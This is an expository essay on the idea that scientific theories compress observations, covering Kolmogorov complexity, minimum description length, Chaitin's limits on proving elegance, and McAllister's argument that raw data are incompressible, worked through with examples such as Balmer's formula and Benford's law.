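# Scientific theories as compressions of observations: the claim and its critics

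## What does it mean to say that scientific theories compress observations?

To compress data is to replace it with a shorter description from which one can recover the data, exactly or approximately. Many scientists and philosophers have said that scientific theories do this for large bodies of observations. For example, Kepler's laws of planetary motion take up a few lines, and with a handful of numbers for each planet they can replace the long tables of positions that the astronomer Tycho Brahe compiled over decades. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz in 1686. The physicist Ernst Mach made it a doctrine about science in the nineteenth century, and in the 1960s three people working independently gave it a mathematical form, now called algorithmic information theory. Philosophers and physicists still dispute the idea, partly because "theories compress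 observations" can mean several different things.

### Strings and the programs that print them

The simplest illustration needs only two strings of thirty binary digits, which Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, sets side by side:

010101010101010101010101010101

011010010110101111010101000101

A sender can replace the first string with the rule "Print '01' 15 times". The second string has no evident pattern, so the sender has to spell it out digit by digit. At this length the rule saves little. It has nineteen characters against the string's thirty digits, and if a computer stores each character in eight bits and each digit in one, the rule takes 152 bits and the string only 30. With a million repetitions of "01", the saving is large, because the string grows to two million digits and the rule grows by only five characters. A patternless string of two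 million digits still needs a description of about two million digits.

To turn this into mathematics one has to fix what counts as a description. Li and Vitányi (1990), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, define a description of a string as an input that some mechanical procedure turns into that string. When the procedure is a computer running a programming language, the description is a program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs x and stops:

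K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is the machine that runs the programs and |p| is the number of bits in the program p. A change of language alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

Some strings have a complexity far below their length. Li and Vitányi give the example of a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones, which a program can specify in about 55 bits, most of which encode the number in binary. Statistical tests have found no significant departure from randomness in the digits of π, yet a short program can print as many of them as we like. So a string can look irregular and still have a very short description that nobody has thought of, and we can't rule this out for Wheeler's second string by inspecting it.

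A string's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the whole string and print it. For a string x of n bits, this gives K(x) ≤ n + c, where c is the length of the printing instruction. A string is incompressible, or algorithmically random, if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself. The overwhelming majority of strings are incompressible, which can be proved by counting alone.

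There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by k bits or more, one needs a description of at most n − k bits. The number of binary strings that short, counting the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

Each description produces at most one string, so the share of n-bit strings that can be shortened by k bits or more is less than 2^(n−k+1) / 2^n, which is one in 2^(k−1). Fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 524,288 by twenty or more. The bound does not depend on n, and it holds for every method of description because the argument assumes only that one description cannot stand for two strings.

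If almost every possible list of numbers resists compression, then a list that shrinks a great deal is very unusual among possible lists. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whom Li and Vitányi quote, made a similar point about coin tosses. A hundred heads in a row are as probable as any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses, but they astonish us because so few sequences follow a rule that we can easily grasp. Laplace concluded that a regular sequence more probably comes from a regular cause than from chance. In this sense, the compression of the planetary tables to a page reflects a fact about the planets, since an arbitrary table would not shrink that much. Why the world should be like this is a further problem.

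No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, it could be used to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least m. Apart from some fixed text, this second program needs only the number m, which takes about log₂ m bits to write down. For large m, the second program would therefore be much shorter than m bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than m bits can print. This contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist. One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs up to a given length for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. The length of that program can only fall, but nobody has a general way to know when it has reached K(x).

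A scientist can therefore prove that a set of data is compressible by producing a shorter description, but cannot prove that a set of data is incompressible once it exceeds a certain size. That size depends on the axioms in use. Li and Vitányi report the theorem that a consistent system of axioms which takes about k bits to state cannot prove the incompressibility of any string much longer than k bits. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, applies the same limit to scientific theories in his lecture *The Halting Probability Omega* (2006). He calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program in the same language has the same output, so an elegant program is the best possible theory of the data it prints. With N bits of axioms, one cannot prove that any program much larger than N bits is elegant. A scientist who had found the shortest theory of a large body of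 facts would therefore, in general, be unable to prove that it was the shortest.

### From ink spots to algorithms

In Chaitin's retelling, Leibniz imagined spattering ink from a quill pen onto a sheet of paper, leaving a finite number of random spots. There is always a mathematical equation whose curve passes exactly through all of them, so the existence of an equation cannot distinguish points that obey a law from points that do not. Leibniz's answer was that points obey a law only if a simple equation fits them. If the only equations that fit are as complicated as the spots themselves, the spots are lawless.

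The mathematician Hermann Weyl took this up in lectures at Yale in 1932. He argued more sharply that if laws may be arbitrarily complicated, the notion of a law becomes empty, because some law can always be found. Weyl also saw that this argument needed a way to measure how complicated a law is. The look of an equation is a poor guide to its complexity. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, ask whether x^100 + 1 is more complicated than ax^17 + bx^2 + cx + d. Intuition does not clearly settle the question, because the first has the higher power, while the second has more terms and four numbers still to fill in.

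Mach came to compression from a different side, by asking what science is for. In a passage of 1894 that Wheeler quotes, Mach held that communicating scientific knowledge always means describing facts in order to spare people new experience, that a "concise, abridged description" also saves the labour of teaching and learning, and that natural laws are nothing more than this. Mach's example was the bending of light. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, quote it at length. One could keep a register of every case in which a ray passes from one substance to another, with its angle of arrival and its angle of departure. Or one could note that the incoming ray, the bent ray and the perpendicular to the surface lie in one plane, and that the angles α and β which the two rays make with the perpendicular satisfy

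sin α / sin β = n,

where n is a fixed number for each pair of substances. The register then reduces to one rule and a short table of values of n. Mach called the purpose of this "economical". The statistician Karl Pearson popularised much the same view in *The Grammar of Science* (1892), where a scientific law is a brief description, a kind of mental shorthand, of the order in which our sense impressions follow one another, and Newton's achievement was to have found a very brief one for the motions of the planets.

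Max Born disliked Mach's emphasis on economy of thought. As Chibbaro and Vulpiani recall, he remarked that the surest way to economise on thinking is to stop, and that the phrase might please engineers but hardly people who think in order to get clear about a problem. This is an objection to Mach's account of why scientists seek theories, not to the observation that the law of refraction is shorter than the register of observations.

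Mach and Pearson lacked the measure of complexity that Weyl noted was missing, and it came from people with other aims. Ray Solomonoff, who had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Chicago, wanted a completely general theory of inferring future data from past data. He published a technical report in 1960 and a long paper in 1964, but they attracted little notice until the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov began to cite the paper in 1968. Kolmogorov had reached the same measure in the mid-1960s, after decades of work on what it means for a sequence to be random. Chaitin was an eighteen-year-old undergraduate in New York when he submitted his first papers on program size in 1965, and he stated the measure in its proper form in a 1969 paper. Li and Vitányi give this chronology, which explains why the measure is called Kolmogorov complexity although Solomonoff was first.

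In the 1964 paper, Solomonoff connected the new measure to science by describing the laws discovered so far as summaries of large amounts of empirical data. Each law, he said, can be turned into "a method of compactly coding the empirical data" that gave rise to it. Chibbaro and Vulpiani, who quote the passage, note that Solomonoff did not refer to Mach. The idea is nearly Mach's, but it replaces a saving of mental labour, which nobody could count, with a saving of symbols.

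Chaitin went furthest in drawing philosophical conclusions. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) argues that a theory, in science or in mathematics, is a program whose output is the facts, and that the smaller of two such programs is the better theory. Leibniz's point about the ink spots can then be stated in terms of bits. Any finite set of facts can be printed out by a program of about the same size as the facts. Such a program explains nothing, and a theory succeeds only to the extent that it is smaller than what it computes. Chaitin's slogan for this is "comprehension is compression". Chaitin allows that people could understand things before computers, but says they could not measure how well.

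The physicist Paul Davies brought the idea to a wide readership. In a 1995 passage quoted by Wheeler and by Chibbaro and Vulpiani, he says that a scientist's job, given some data, is to find a suitable compression. His example is the planets. Newton's laws link their positions at all times to their positions and velocities at one initial time. Recording one planet's position daily for a century as three coordinates takes about 110,000 numbers. Given Newton's laws and the masses of the bodies, six numbers per planet can replace these, three for its position on the first day and three for its velocity (real measurements also contain errors, which an exact description has to record as well). Davies adds that the compression should express "the causal linkages involved". This demands more than shortness, because a short formula might reproduce a table of positions without stating what causes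 what.

### What Barrow adds to Mach

The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in *Pi in the Sky* (1992, p. 247) that "Science is, at root, just the search for compression in the world," a sentence Wolff (2018) quotes as a starting point in *The SP theory of intelligence and the representation and processing of knowledge*. Barrow had argued for this view in *Theories of Everything* (1991), and the revised edition of 2007 describes a procedure, in a passage reproduced in Bailey and Borwein's *John D. Barrow's "New Theories of Everything"*. Scientists list sequences of observed data and try to formulate algorithms that represent them compactly. They then test the algorithms by predicting the next terms of the sequence and comparing the predictions with what they observe. In a public lecture, *Is the world simple or complicated?*, Barrow described people who only record where the planets are as "cosmic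 civil servants" filling up filing cabinets. Science starts when a rule replaces the files. Anyone with a telescope can then check the rule against the planets' later positions, and it is discarded if it fails.

Mach had also said that the law of refraction lets us reconstruct future cases along with present ones, but in that passage he treats prediction as one more convenience of having the law. Barrow makes it the test of whether the abbreviation was any good, which adds a requirement that the definition of compression does not contain. Kolmogorov complexity concerns a program that prints the observed string and stops, so "Print '01' 15 times" reproduces Wheeler's first string perfectly but implies nothing about a thirty-first digit.

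A program yields a prediction only if it runs past the observed data. In Li and Vitányi's account of theory formation, the candidate theories are therefore programs that compute infinite sequences beginning with the observations so far. Many programs can fit the same observations. Suppose the data are thirty digits, "01" repeated fifteen times. One program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" fifteen times and then only ones. Both reproduce the thirty digits, but the first prints a 0 next and the second prints a 1. The first is shorter in any ordinary programming language because it needs no count and no second instruction. Someone who expects a 0 is relying on the shorter program, which is an extra assumption. Barrow's test can show afterwards that the assumption worked in a given case, but it gives no reason in advance to expect that it will.

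Li and Vitányi, who have done much to spread the idea among computer scientists, state it more cautiously than Barrow. In their 1990 survey, they write that "the metaphor of natural law being a compressed description of observations" is "singularly appealing" because it gives substance to the view that a law is better if it describes more observations. They add that, conversely, sufficiently random observations obey no law except their own description. In a shorter essay, *Philosophical Issues in Kolmogorov Complexity*, they drop the word "metaphor" and invite the reader to consider theory formation as "the process of obtaining a compact description of the past observations". They are still proposing one way to model science, and they do not argue in either text that science could be nothing else.

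### Four claims

In a few sentences on why the world is intelligible, which Bailey and Borwein reproduce, Barrow makes four different claims that are easy to confuse. He states that we replace observations with abbreviated statements, that we call these abbreviations laws of nature, that the law of gravitation gives us future positions that no archive of past positions could, and that the intelligibility of the world amounts to its compressibility. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the others.

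The claim about practice is that scientists compress observations when they find laws. Because it is a claim about history and working methods, it can be checked against real data and the laws that people drew from them. A related descriptive thesis, that people pick the simplest theory compatible with the evidence, dates back to Wittgenstein in 1922 at the latest, according to *Philosophical Applications of Kolmogorov's Complexity Measure*. Tradition credits William of Ockham with a version closer to advice. The philosopher James McAllister rejects the claim about practice outright. In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, he argues that the data scientists actually collect are incompressible, and that laws only "pick out patterns that data sets exhibit with a certain noise".

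The claim about laws is a definition. Wheeler says that something is a law of nature if and only if it is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about the universe, not just the data anyone has collected. He notes that the claim about practice does not establish this definition. The philosopher David Lewis held that laws are the axioms of the deductive system that best balances simplicity and information about the world, and David Armstrong held that they are relations of necessity between properties. Either could agree that laws help us compress data but deny that this is what makes them laws. Chibbaro and Vulpiani take a position of this kind, granting that a law gives us "a sort of compression" but holding that laws represent more than that. The definition doesn't depend on the claim about practice either. Wheeler points out that Kepler may never have been looking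 for a compression, and that this would not count against the definition, because the shortest description of the universe is the same whether or not anyone searches for it.

The claim about truth is that a shorter theory is more likely to be true, or to predict well. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, say it is widely believed that the better a theory compresses the data, the better it predicts new data, and they set out to prove a version of this. Mach's position does not require this belief, since a librarian can prefer a short catalogue without thinking that short catalogues are more accurate. The definition of laws does not imply it either. The shortest exact description of everything that ever happens is trivially correct about all of it, but a scientist has data on only a fragment, and the shortest description of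 that fragment may be wrong about the rest.

Li and Vitányi illustrate the difficulty with a story borrowed from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. Emma, who has never eaten a banana or been on a train, travels from New York to Pittsburgh with a bag of bananas. The train enters a tunnel as she takes her first bite, leaves it as she takes her second, and so on for the whole journey. She concludes that every odd-numbered bite of a banana makes you blind and every even-numbered bite cures you. Her rule is false, even though it is short, compresses the record of the journey without error, and would have predicted the effect of each bite until the bananas ran out. A defender of the claim about truth can fairly reply that the rule is economical only while the record is small. If Emma ate a banana at home, her rule would need an exception, whereas a theory about tunnels would not. But this reply appeals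 to data that Emma did not have, and the claim about truth was supposed to guide people in her position.

The last claim is that to understand or explain something is to compress it. Emma's rule counts against this claim too, at least if "compress" refers only to the data in hand, because she has a perfect summary of the journey but no idea what was going on. Yet someone can hold this claim without holding any of the other three. Chaitin applies it to pure mathematics, where a set of axioms is a short program for producing a great many theorems. Pure mathematics has no observations of nature to compress and no laws of nature to define, and how well an axiom system summarizes its theorems does not depend on whether shorter systems are more often true.

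## How is the length of a theory measured?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a table of measurements is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole table, errors included. A scientist would call only part of that program the theory. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, write the description of a record of astronomical observations as pd, where p contains the laws of gravity and the settings for the particular observations, and d contains the measurement errors. Anyone who compares two theories of the same record has to count the bits in both p and d.

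### The theory and what it leaves over

A two-part description states a theory M first and then the data D with the help of that theory. Its total length is

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the theory and L(D|M) is the number it takes to recover the data from there. The second part holds the residuals, meaning whatever the theory leaves open, such as errors and deviations.

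Neither length is a sensible score by itself. If only L(D|M) counted, the best theory would be a copy of the data, which leaves no residuals but is as long as the data. Grünwald and Vitányi describe this as overfitting, because the copy includes every accident of the data. Scoring by L(M) alone would favor an empty theory, which they describe as underfitting and which leaves the entire data set as residuals.

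Suppose a coin lands heads 800 times in 1,000 tosses, and a sender wants to transmit the sequence to a receiver who knows how many tosses there were. At one bit per toss this takes 1,000 bits. If both parties know that heads has a probability of 0.8, they can agree on a code that gives short descriptions to the likelier sequences. In the best such code a head costs −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, and a tail costs −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.32 bits. The total is

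800 × 0.322 + 200 × 2.322 ≈ 722 bits.

No code can use a third of a bit for a single toss, but a code for whole sequences can come within about one bit of this total.

The sender must also state the bias. Five bits can specify one of 32 evenly spaced values, and rounding 0.8 to the nearest of them adds at most slightly more than one bit to the residuals. Further decimal places would lengthen the statement of the bias more than they shortened the residuals, because 1,000 tosses do not determine the bias any more finely than that. The whole description therefore takes about 727 bits. With 510 heads, stating a bias of 0.51 would shorten the description of the tosses by only 0.3 bits and still take five bits, so the theory that the coin is fair would give the shorter total. Stating the bias starts to shorten the total at about 542 heads.

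A dropped ball gives an example with more parameters. Suppose someone records how far it has fallen, to the nearest centimetre, at 100 known moments during the first second, with typical errors of 2 centimetres. At nine bits per reading, a plain list takes 900 bits. The candidate theories are curves of increasing flexibility: a constant, a straight line, a parabola and so on. For the lengths one can use the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation that appears in *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*. It charges (n/2) log₂ σ² bits for n residuals with variance σ², and ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, which is 3.3 bits when n is 100. The formula leaves out a constant, here about two bits per reading. The residuals are typically 146 centimetres around the best constant, 37 around the best line and 2 around the best parabola, which gives these totals:

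| Curve | Parameters, including the size of the errors | Bits for parameters | Bits for residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 7 | 924 | 931 |
| Straight line | 3 | 10 | 724 | 734 |
| Parabola | 4 | 13 | 305 | 318 |
| Cubic | 5 | 17 | 304 | 321 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 11 | 37 | 299 | 336 |

The constant gives a longer total than the plain list. The parabola, which is Galileo's law of falling bodies, gives the shortest. Each coefficient added to the parabola shortens the residuals by about 0.7 bits on average, because it can fit some of the errors by chance, but takes 3.3 bits to state. A polynomial of degree 99 could pass through every reading, but its hundred coefficients would take as many bits as the list itself, because they would have to distinguish this list from all other possible lists.

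### Code lengths as probabilities

The prices of 0.32 and 2.32 bits come from a general correspondence between codes and probabilities. If a receiver is to know where one code word ends and the next begins, no code word may be the beginning of another. Once 0 is a code word, for instance, every other word has to start with 1, so the word 0 has used up half of all the possibilities. A word of length l uses up a fraction 2^(−l), and these fractions cannot add up to more than one:

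Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1.

The numbers 2^(−l(x)) can therefore serve as probabilities. Conversely, anyone who has probabilities P(x) can build a code whose word lengths are −log₂ P(x), rounded up. An outcome with a probability of one in eight gets a three-bit codeword. If the data follow P, no code has an average length below the average of −log₂ P(x).

Vitányi and Li use this correspondence to connect two-part descriptions with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a theory after the data are in:

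P(M|D) = P(D|M) P(M) / P(D).

Here P(M) is the prior, the probability of the theory before the data. Taking negative logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

−log₂ P(M|D) = −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D|M) + log₂ P(D).

If theories are coded in −log₂ P(M) bits and data in −log₂ P(D|M) bits, the first two terms on the right are L(M) + L(D|M). The last term is the same for every theory, so the theory with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability. Each bit by which its description is shorter than a rival's doubles its probability relative to that rival.

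This holds only for the prior built into the code. For example, a code might use one bit to say whether a coin is fair or biased and, for a biased coin, five more to specify the bias. That amounts to a prior of 1/2 for the fair coin and 1/64 for each of the 32 biases. If the coin lands heads 550 times in 1,000 tosses, the fair-coin description takes 1,001 bits and the biased one about 999, so the biased-coin description is shorter. Someone who thinks that only one coin in a thousand is biased would use a code that takes about ten bits to announce a biased coin and almost none to announce a fair one. For the same tosses, the totals would then be 1,000 bits for the fair coin and about 1,008 for the biased one, which reverses the ranking.

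Shalizi writes in the survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* that choosing models by description length has worked very well in many applications, but mostly because scientists carefully tune the code for models so that those that generalize badly get long descriptions. Shalizi considers this tuning legitimate, but it relies on the scientist's judgement. A malicious scientist could always choose a code that describes the data at hand in one bit.

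Vitányi and Li propose fixing the prior by using Kolmogorov complexity for both lengths, so that the quantity to minimize is K(M) + K(D|M), where K(D|M) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when given the theory M as input. The corresponding prior gives a theory a probability of roughly 2^(−K(M)). They show that this ideal method agrees with Bayes's rule under that prior if the data are typical of the theories under consideration. A run of 1,000 heads, which is not typical of a fair coin, shows how the two can disagree. The fair-coin theory gives the run a probability of 2^(−1000), so Bayes's rule gives the theory a penalty of 1,000 bits. But a very short program prints 1,000 heads with or without the theory as input, so K(D|M) is small and the ideal method penalizes the theory much less than it should for fitting the data badly.

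### Minimum message length and minimum description length

Two practical methods grew out of the two-part description. The older one, minimum message length (MML), began with Wallace and Boulton's *An information measure for classification* (1968). To measure how good a classification is, they treated it as an economical way to encode the attributes of the things classified. If specimens fall into real groups, one can describe each group once and record only how each specimen differs from its group. Extra groups shorten the records but take bits to describe. In the first tests of their program, SNOB, its classifications agreed well with conventional taxonomy.

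Minimum description length (MDL) came ten years later, from work on time series. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the model one assumes for it. Minimizing that number determines both how many parameters the model should have and their values. According to Vitányi and Li, Solomonoff's work inspired Rissanen but was unknown to Wallace and his co-authors.

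MML and MDL differ mainly over priors. According to *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, MML lets the user specify a suitable prior for each problem, while MDL uses one universal prior, which Rissanen justified by Ockham's razor. In practice this difference is smaller, since MML users generally fall back on a default prior. The methods also differ in philosophy. Grünwald and Vitányi say that MDL treats a probability distribution as a language for expressing regularities in the data. The distribution need not be the process that generated the data or anyone's degree of belief. A statistician using MDL can describe the tosses with a bias of 0.8 without asserting that the coin has a true bias.

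Newer versions of MDL often do without a separate statement of the theory. For the coin, sender and receiver can agree that after h heads in t tosses the next toss has a probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) of being heads. Both start at one half and adjust as the tosses come in, and the sender never states a bias. For 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, in any order, this code takes

log₂ [1001 × C(1000, 800)] ≈ 727 bits,

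where C(1000, 800) is the number of sequences with exactly 800 heads. This matches the two-part total. The cost of the parameter has moved into the early tosses, when the running estimate is still poor.

### Separating regularity from noise

All the codes so far are lossless, because the receiver recovers every toss. Lossy compression gives up some detail for a shorter description, and Kolmogorov proposed a way to decide which detail to give up in two talks in 1974. His models are finite sets of strings. If a set S contains the data x, one can recover x exactly from a description of S, which takes K(S) bits, and the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log₂ |S| bits. The Kolmogorov structure function is

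h_x(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }.

For each budget of α bits for the model, it gives the smallest number of bits that must remain in the residuals.

For the 1,000 tosses, leaving aside small fixed overheads, the function starts at 1,000 bits, because a model described in almost no bits can only be the set of all sequences of that length. Stating the number of heads takes about ten bits. This narrows the model to the set of sequences with exactly 800 heads and reduces the residuals to 717 bits. If the sequence has no further pattern, each bit added to the model after that removes only one bit from the residuals, for example by stating which half of the list of remaining sequences contains x, then which quarter, and so on. The process ends with the set that contains only x, which takes 727 bits to describe and leaves no residuals.

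Once the model reaches ten bits, the total stays at about 727 bits, so total length alone gives no reason to prefer the set of 800-head sequences to a bare copy of the data. Kolmogorov's theory therefore uses the simplest model that reaches the shortest total, called the minimal sufficient statistic. For this sequence, that model describes the regularity in ten bits and leaves 717 bits of noise.

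A lossy description can keep the model and omit the sequence's position among those that fit the model. The receiver learns only that there were 800 heads and picks a sequence with 800 heads at random, which will differ from the original but have similar statistical properties. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a picture of rain. The sender transmits only that it is raining, and the receiver places the drops at random.

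Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* divides the information in a string into a model and an accidental part. In one example, an observer records the pattern "10" thirteen times and stops. The instruction to repeat the pattern belongs to the model, but the number 13 belongs to the accidental part, because the observer stopped at an arbitrary moment. Vitányi also proves that for some strings the simplest adequate model is the string itself, which leaves almost no accidental part. Kolmogorov questioned whether highly complex strings of this kind can occur in nature.

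### Why nobody can certify the shortest theory

The structure function and the ideal form of MDL both rest on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Running all the short programs to see which ones print the data does not solve the problem, because a program that has not stopped might still print the data later or might run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that run forever.

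In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) reproduces a proof that any program that is never wrong about a string's Kolmogorov complexity can give a value for only finitely many strings. For any limit on search time and any margin of error, a search for shorter programs overestimates the complexity of infinitely many strings by more than that margin.

Chaitin's theorem limits how large a program one can prove to be elegant, meaning that no smaller program has the same output. To prove it, Chaitin imagines a program P that searches the theorems of some system of axioms for a proof that a particular program larger than P is elegant. As soon as P finds one, it runs that program and prints the output. P would then be a smaller program with the same output as one that the axioms had proved elegant. This cannot happen if the axioms prove only true theorems, so they cannot prove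 that any particular program larger than P is elegant.

Most of P is the part that generates the theorems. If that part takes N bits and the rest takes c bits, no program larger than N + c bits can be proved elegant from the axioms. Infinitely many programs are elegant, so the axioms can prove this of only finitely many of them. By contrast, it is easy to prove that a theory is shorter than its known rivals.

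MML and MDL avoid both obstacles by comparing only a limited set of theories. For example, a computer can compare the totals for every polynomial up to the ninth degree under a fixed code for the coefficients. The polynomial with the smallest total is the shortest theory of that kind under that code, but a quite different description may be shorter.

### The dispute over file compressors

Many researchers estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of their data by running the data through a file compressor such as gzip and measuring the size of the output. Vitányi defends this method for what he calls natural data. He grants that one never knows how close the estimate is, but he assumes that such data contain no complicated mathematical constructs like the digits of π, and that their regularities are mainly ones a good compressor finds. If so, the true complexity is not much smaller than the size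 of the compressed file.

Shalizi calls the practice "simply a confused idea" and tested it in *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* (2003). A program of about 15,600 bytes generated a sequence of 100 million zeros and ones that looked random but came from a simple rule. The gzip-compressed sequence and its decompressor together took about 15.9 million bytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the program. Packing the digits eight to a byte would have taken only 12.5 million. Shalizi concedes that the structure in such a generator's output is unusually hard to detect, and Vitányi's assumption excludes such cases. But researchers who use gzip usually do not know what produced their data, so they cannot check the assumption.

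In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020), a reply to Vitányi, Zenil argues that common compressors do little more than count repetitions, so they miss even the rule behind 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and so on. Zenil instead runs trillions of very small Turing machines (idealized computers) and counts how often each short string comes out. A string that many machines produce gets a low complexity. This relies on a theorem that a string's complexity equals −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints it, up to a constant. Vitányi objects that the constant may well exceed 100 bits, while the complexities in question are below about 20. Zenil does not claim to have the constant under control, but answers that the rankings stay much the same across different kinds of machine and that compressors are of little use for strings under about 1,000 bits. The stable rankings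 suggest that the method measures something about short strings, but they put no limit on the constant.

Despite the dispute, a compressor can still be used to show that data are compressible. They are if the compressed file and the decompressor together are smaller than the data. If the total is not smaller, very little follows, as Shalizi's 100 million digits show. A failure to compress real observations may therefore reflect only the choice of program.

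### Rival theories as compressors

Two theories can be compared without knowing the true complexity of anything. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) builds a scientific method on this, starting with a thought experiment. A physicist launches a ball and predicts from Newton's laws that it will land after 2 seconds. A self-styled shaman predicts that it will land after between 1 and 30 seconds. The ball lands after 2.134 seconds, within the shaman's range, and the shaman declares victory.

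Sophie answers by turning both predictions into probabilities and then into code lengths. Suppose her prediction from Newton's theory is a bell curve centered on 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and the shaman's spreads its probability evenly over 29 seconds. Her prediction then gives the actual result about 35 times the probability density that the shaman's does, which saves about five bits on this launch. Over many launches the savings add up, so the better theory produces a smaller file.

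Burfoot's compression rate method scores theories by how well they compress a large shared database that researchers assemble about some phenomenon. Each theory must be written as a compression program, and a theory that nobody can write in this form does not count as scientific. The score is the size of the compressed database plus the size of the program. Researchers adopt one theory as the current champion, and a rival with a lower score replaces it. A referee can check the result by running the program and confirming that the decompressed data match the original exactly.

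The program's size has to count because the program could otherwise contain the data itself. In Burfoot's second story, an accident has destroyed the only apparatus that could produce new data, so Sophie tests her theory on the existing records. Her theory compresses them from 870 billion bits to 3.3 billion, with a program of negligible size. A rival theory with many adjustable parameters compresses them to 2.1 billion bits, but its program takes up another 6.7 billion, for a total of 8.8 billion.

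Burfoot regards the score as a measure of predictive power, which assumes that the theory with the shortest total also predicts best. Which theory scores better also depends on the size of the database. The rival saves 1.2 billion bits on the existing records, and its program would stay the same length as more records were added. If it went on saving at the same rate, its total would become shorter than that of Sophie's theory once the database was about six times as large.

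## Can real observations be compressed?

Burfoot's method for ranking theories assumes that a good theory makes a database of observations smaller. McAllister denies this in the 2003 paper that rejects the claim about practice, arguing that the data scientists actually collect are incompressible. The thesis is about raw data, before anyone has removed errors, biases or the effects of disturbances. McAllister thinks it sounds wrong to most people because they picture cleaned-up data.

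Wheeler finds four arguments for the thesis in McAllister's writings. They are based on the record of past laws, statistical tests, the amount of information in data, and the local causes that disturb every measurement.

### Balmer's formula in bits

The historical argument concerns laws that people found by fitting curves to data, with little theory to guide them. McAllister's examples are Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, Planck's law of the radiation from hot bodies, and the formula for the spectrum of hydrogen that Johann Balmer found in 1884. If any laws compress data, these should, yet none of them exactly reproduces the measurements available at the time, or later ones. McAllister adds that he could find no scientist who had claimed in print that a particular law compressed a particular data set.

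Glowing hydrogen emits light at sharply defined wavelengths, which appear as lines in its spectrum. Balmer's formula for them is

λ = B n² / (n² − 4),

where n is 3, 4, 5 and so on, and B is a constant of about 364.56 nanometres. The first four values are 656.21, 486.08, 434.00 and 410.13 nanometres. Balmer's data agreed with the formula to within one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this "an impressive achievement" but denies that it is a compression, because the match is not exact.

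A two-part description does not need the formula to match the observations exactly. Specifying a number to one part in 40,000 takes log₂ 40,000, or about 15, binary digits (bits), so the formula gives roughly the first 15 bits of each wavelength and a sender transmits only the rest. If a better instrument measures each wavelength to 23 bits, about one part in eight million, the plain list takes 23 bits per line and the list of residuals about eight. Extra precision lengthens both lists equally, so the saving stays at about 15 bits per line.

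The sender also has to state the formula. The constant B takes about 15 bits, because any error in B causes a proportional error in every wavelength. The expression B*n*n/(n*n-4) has thirteen characters, which take 104 bits at eight bits each. The total is 119 bits, and eight lines save about 120. The formula therefore breaks even at about the eighth line, and with thirty it would save a net 330 bits or so.

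Balmer began with the four lines in the visible spectrum, for which the formula saves 60 bits but takes 119 bits to write. The break-even point depends on the language used. A code designed for short formulas might use four bits per symbol, which would shorten the formula to 67 bits and lower the break-even point to five lines. A general programming language might need a loop to print the lines and an instruction to add the residuals, which could raise the break-even point above twenty lines. So McAllister has a point about Balmer's original data, but the obstacle is the small number of lines. A longer list could be compressed despite the inexact match.

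Wheeler suggests that an optimist could argue that better instruments might have given Balmer data that fitted the formula exactly. This seems doubtful, because finer instruments later showed that the lines are split into closely spaced components, which the formula leaves out. The defence also doesn't depend on an exact fit, because the formula still saves 15 bits per line.

### Do raw data pass for random?

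McAllister's statistical argument is that raw data pass standard tests of randomness. One test is whether all symbols are equally common. He admits that data fail it because of Benford's law, under which about 30.1% of the numbers in many tables of physical quantities begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. A code that gives shorter codewords to more common first digits needs an average of 2.88 bits per first digit, compared with 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely. This saves about 290 bits in a table of a thousand numbers, even before anyone looks for a scientific law.

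McAllister thinks the Benford pattern in first digits may come from the units that scientists happen to use. Wheeler replies that changing the units is a way of processing the data, while the thesis is about raw data. Changing the units also would not remove the pattern, because Benford's distribution is the only distribution of first digits that stays the same under every change of units.

A second test is to look for correlations. If someone warms a gas one degree at a time and records its pressure, volume and temperature, the three columns will be closely correlated, as the gas law describes. McAllister answers that this closeness depends on the scale. Readings of 999, 1000 and 1001 look tightly bunched, but with a different zero point they become −1, 0 and 1, which look scattered. Wheeler objects that this would make randomness arbitrary. The example counts against McAllister when the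 readings are measured in bits. A number near 1,000 takes about ten bits to write, whereas a choice between −1, 0 and 1 takes fewer than two. Moving the zero point therefore compresses a long list of such readings, because one can state 1,000 once and then record only the differences.

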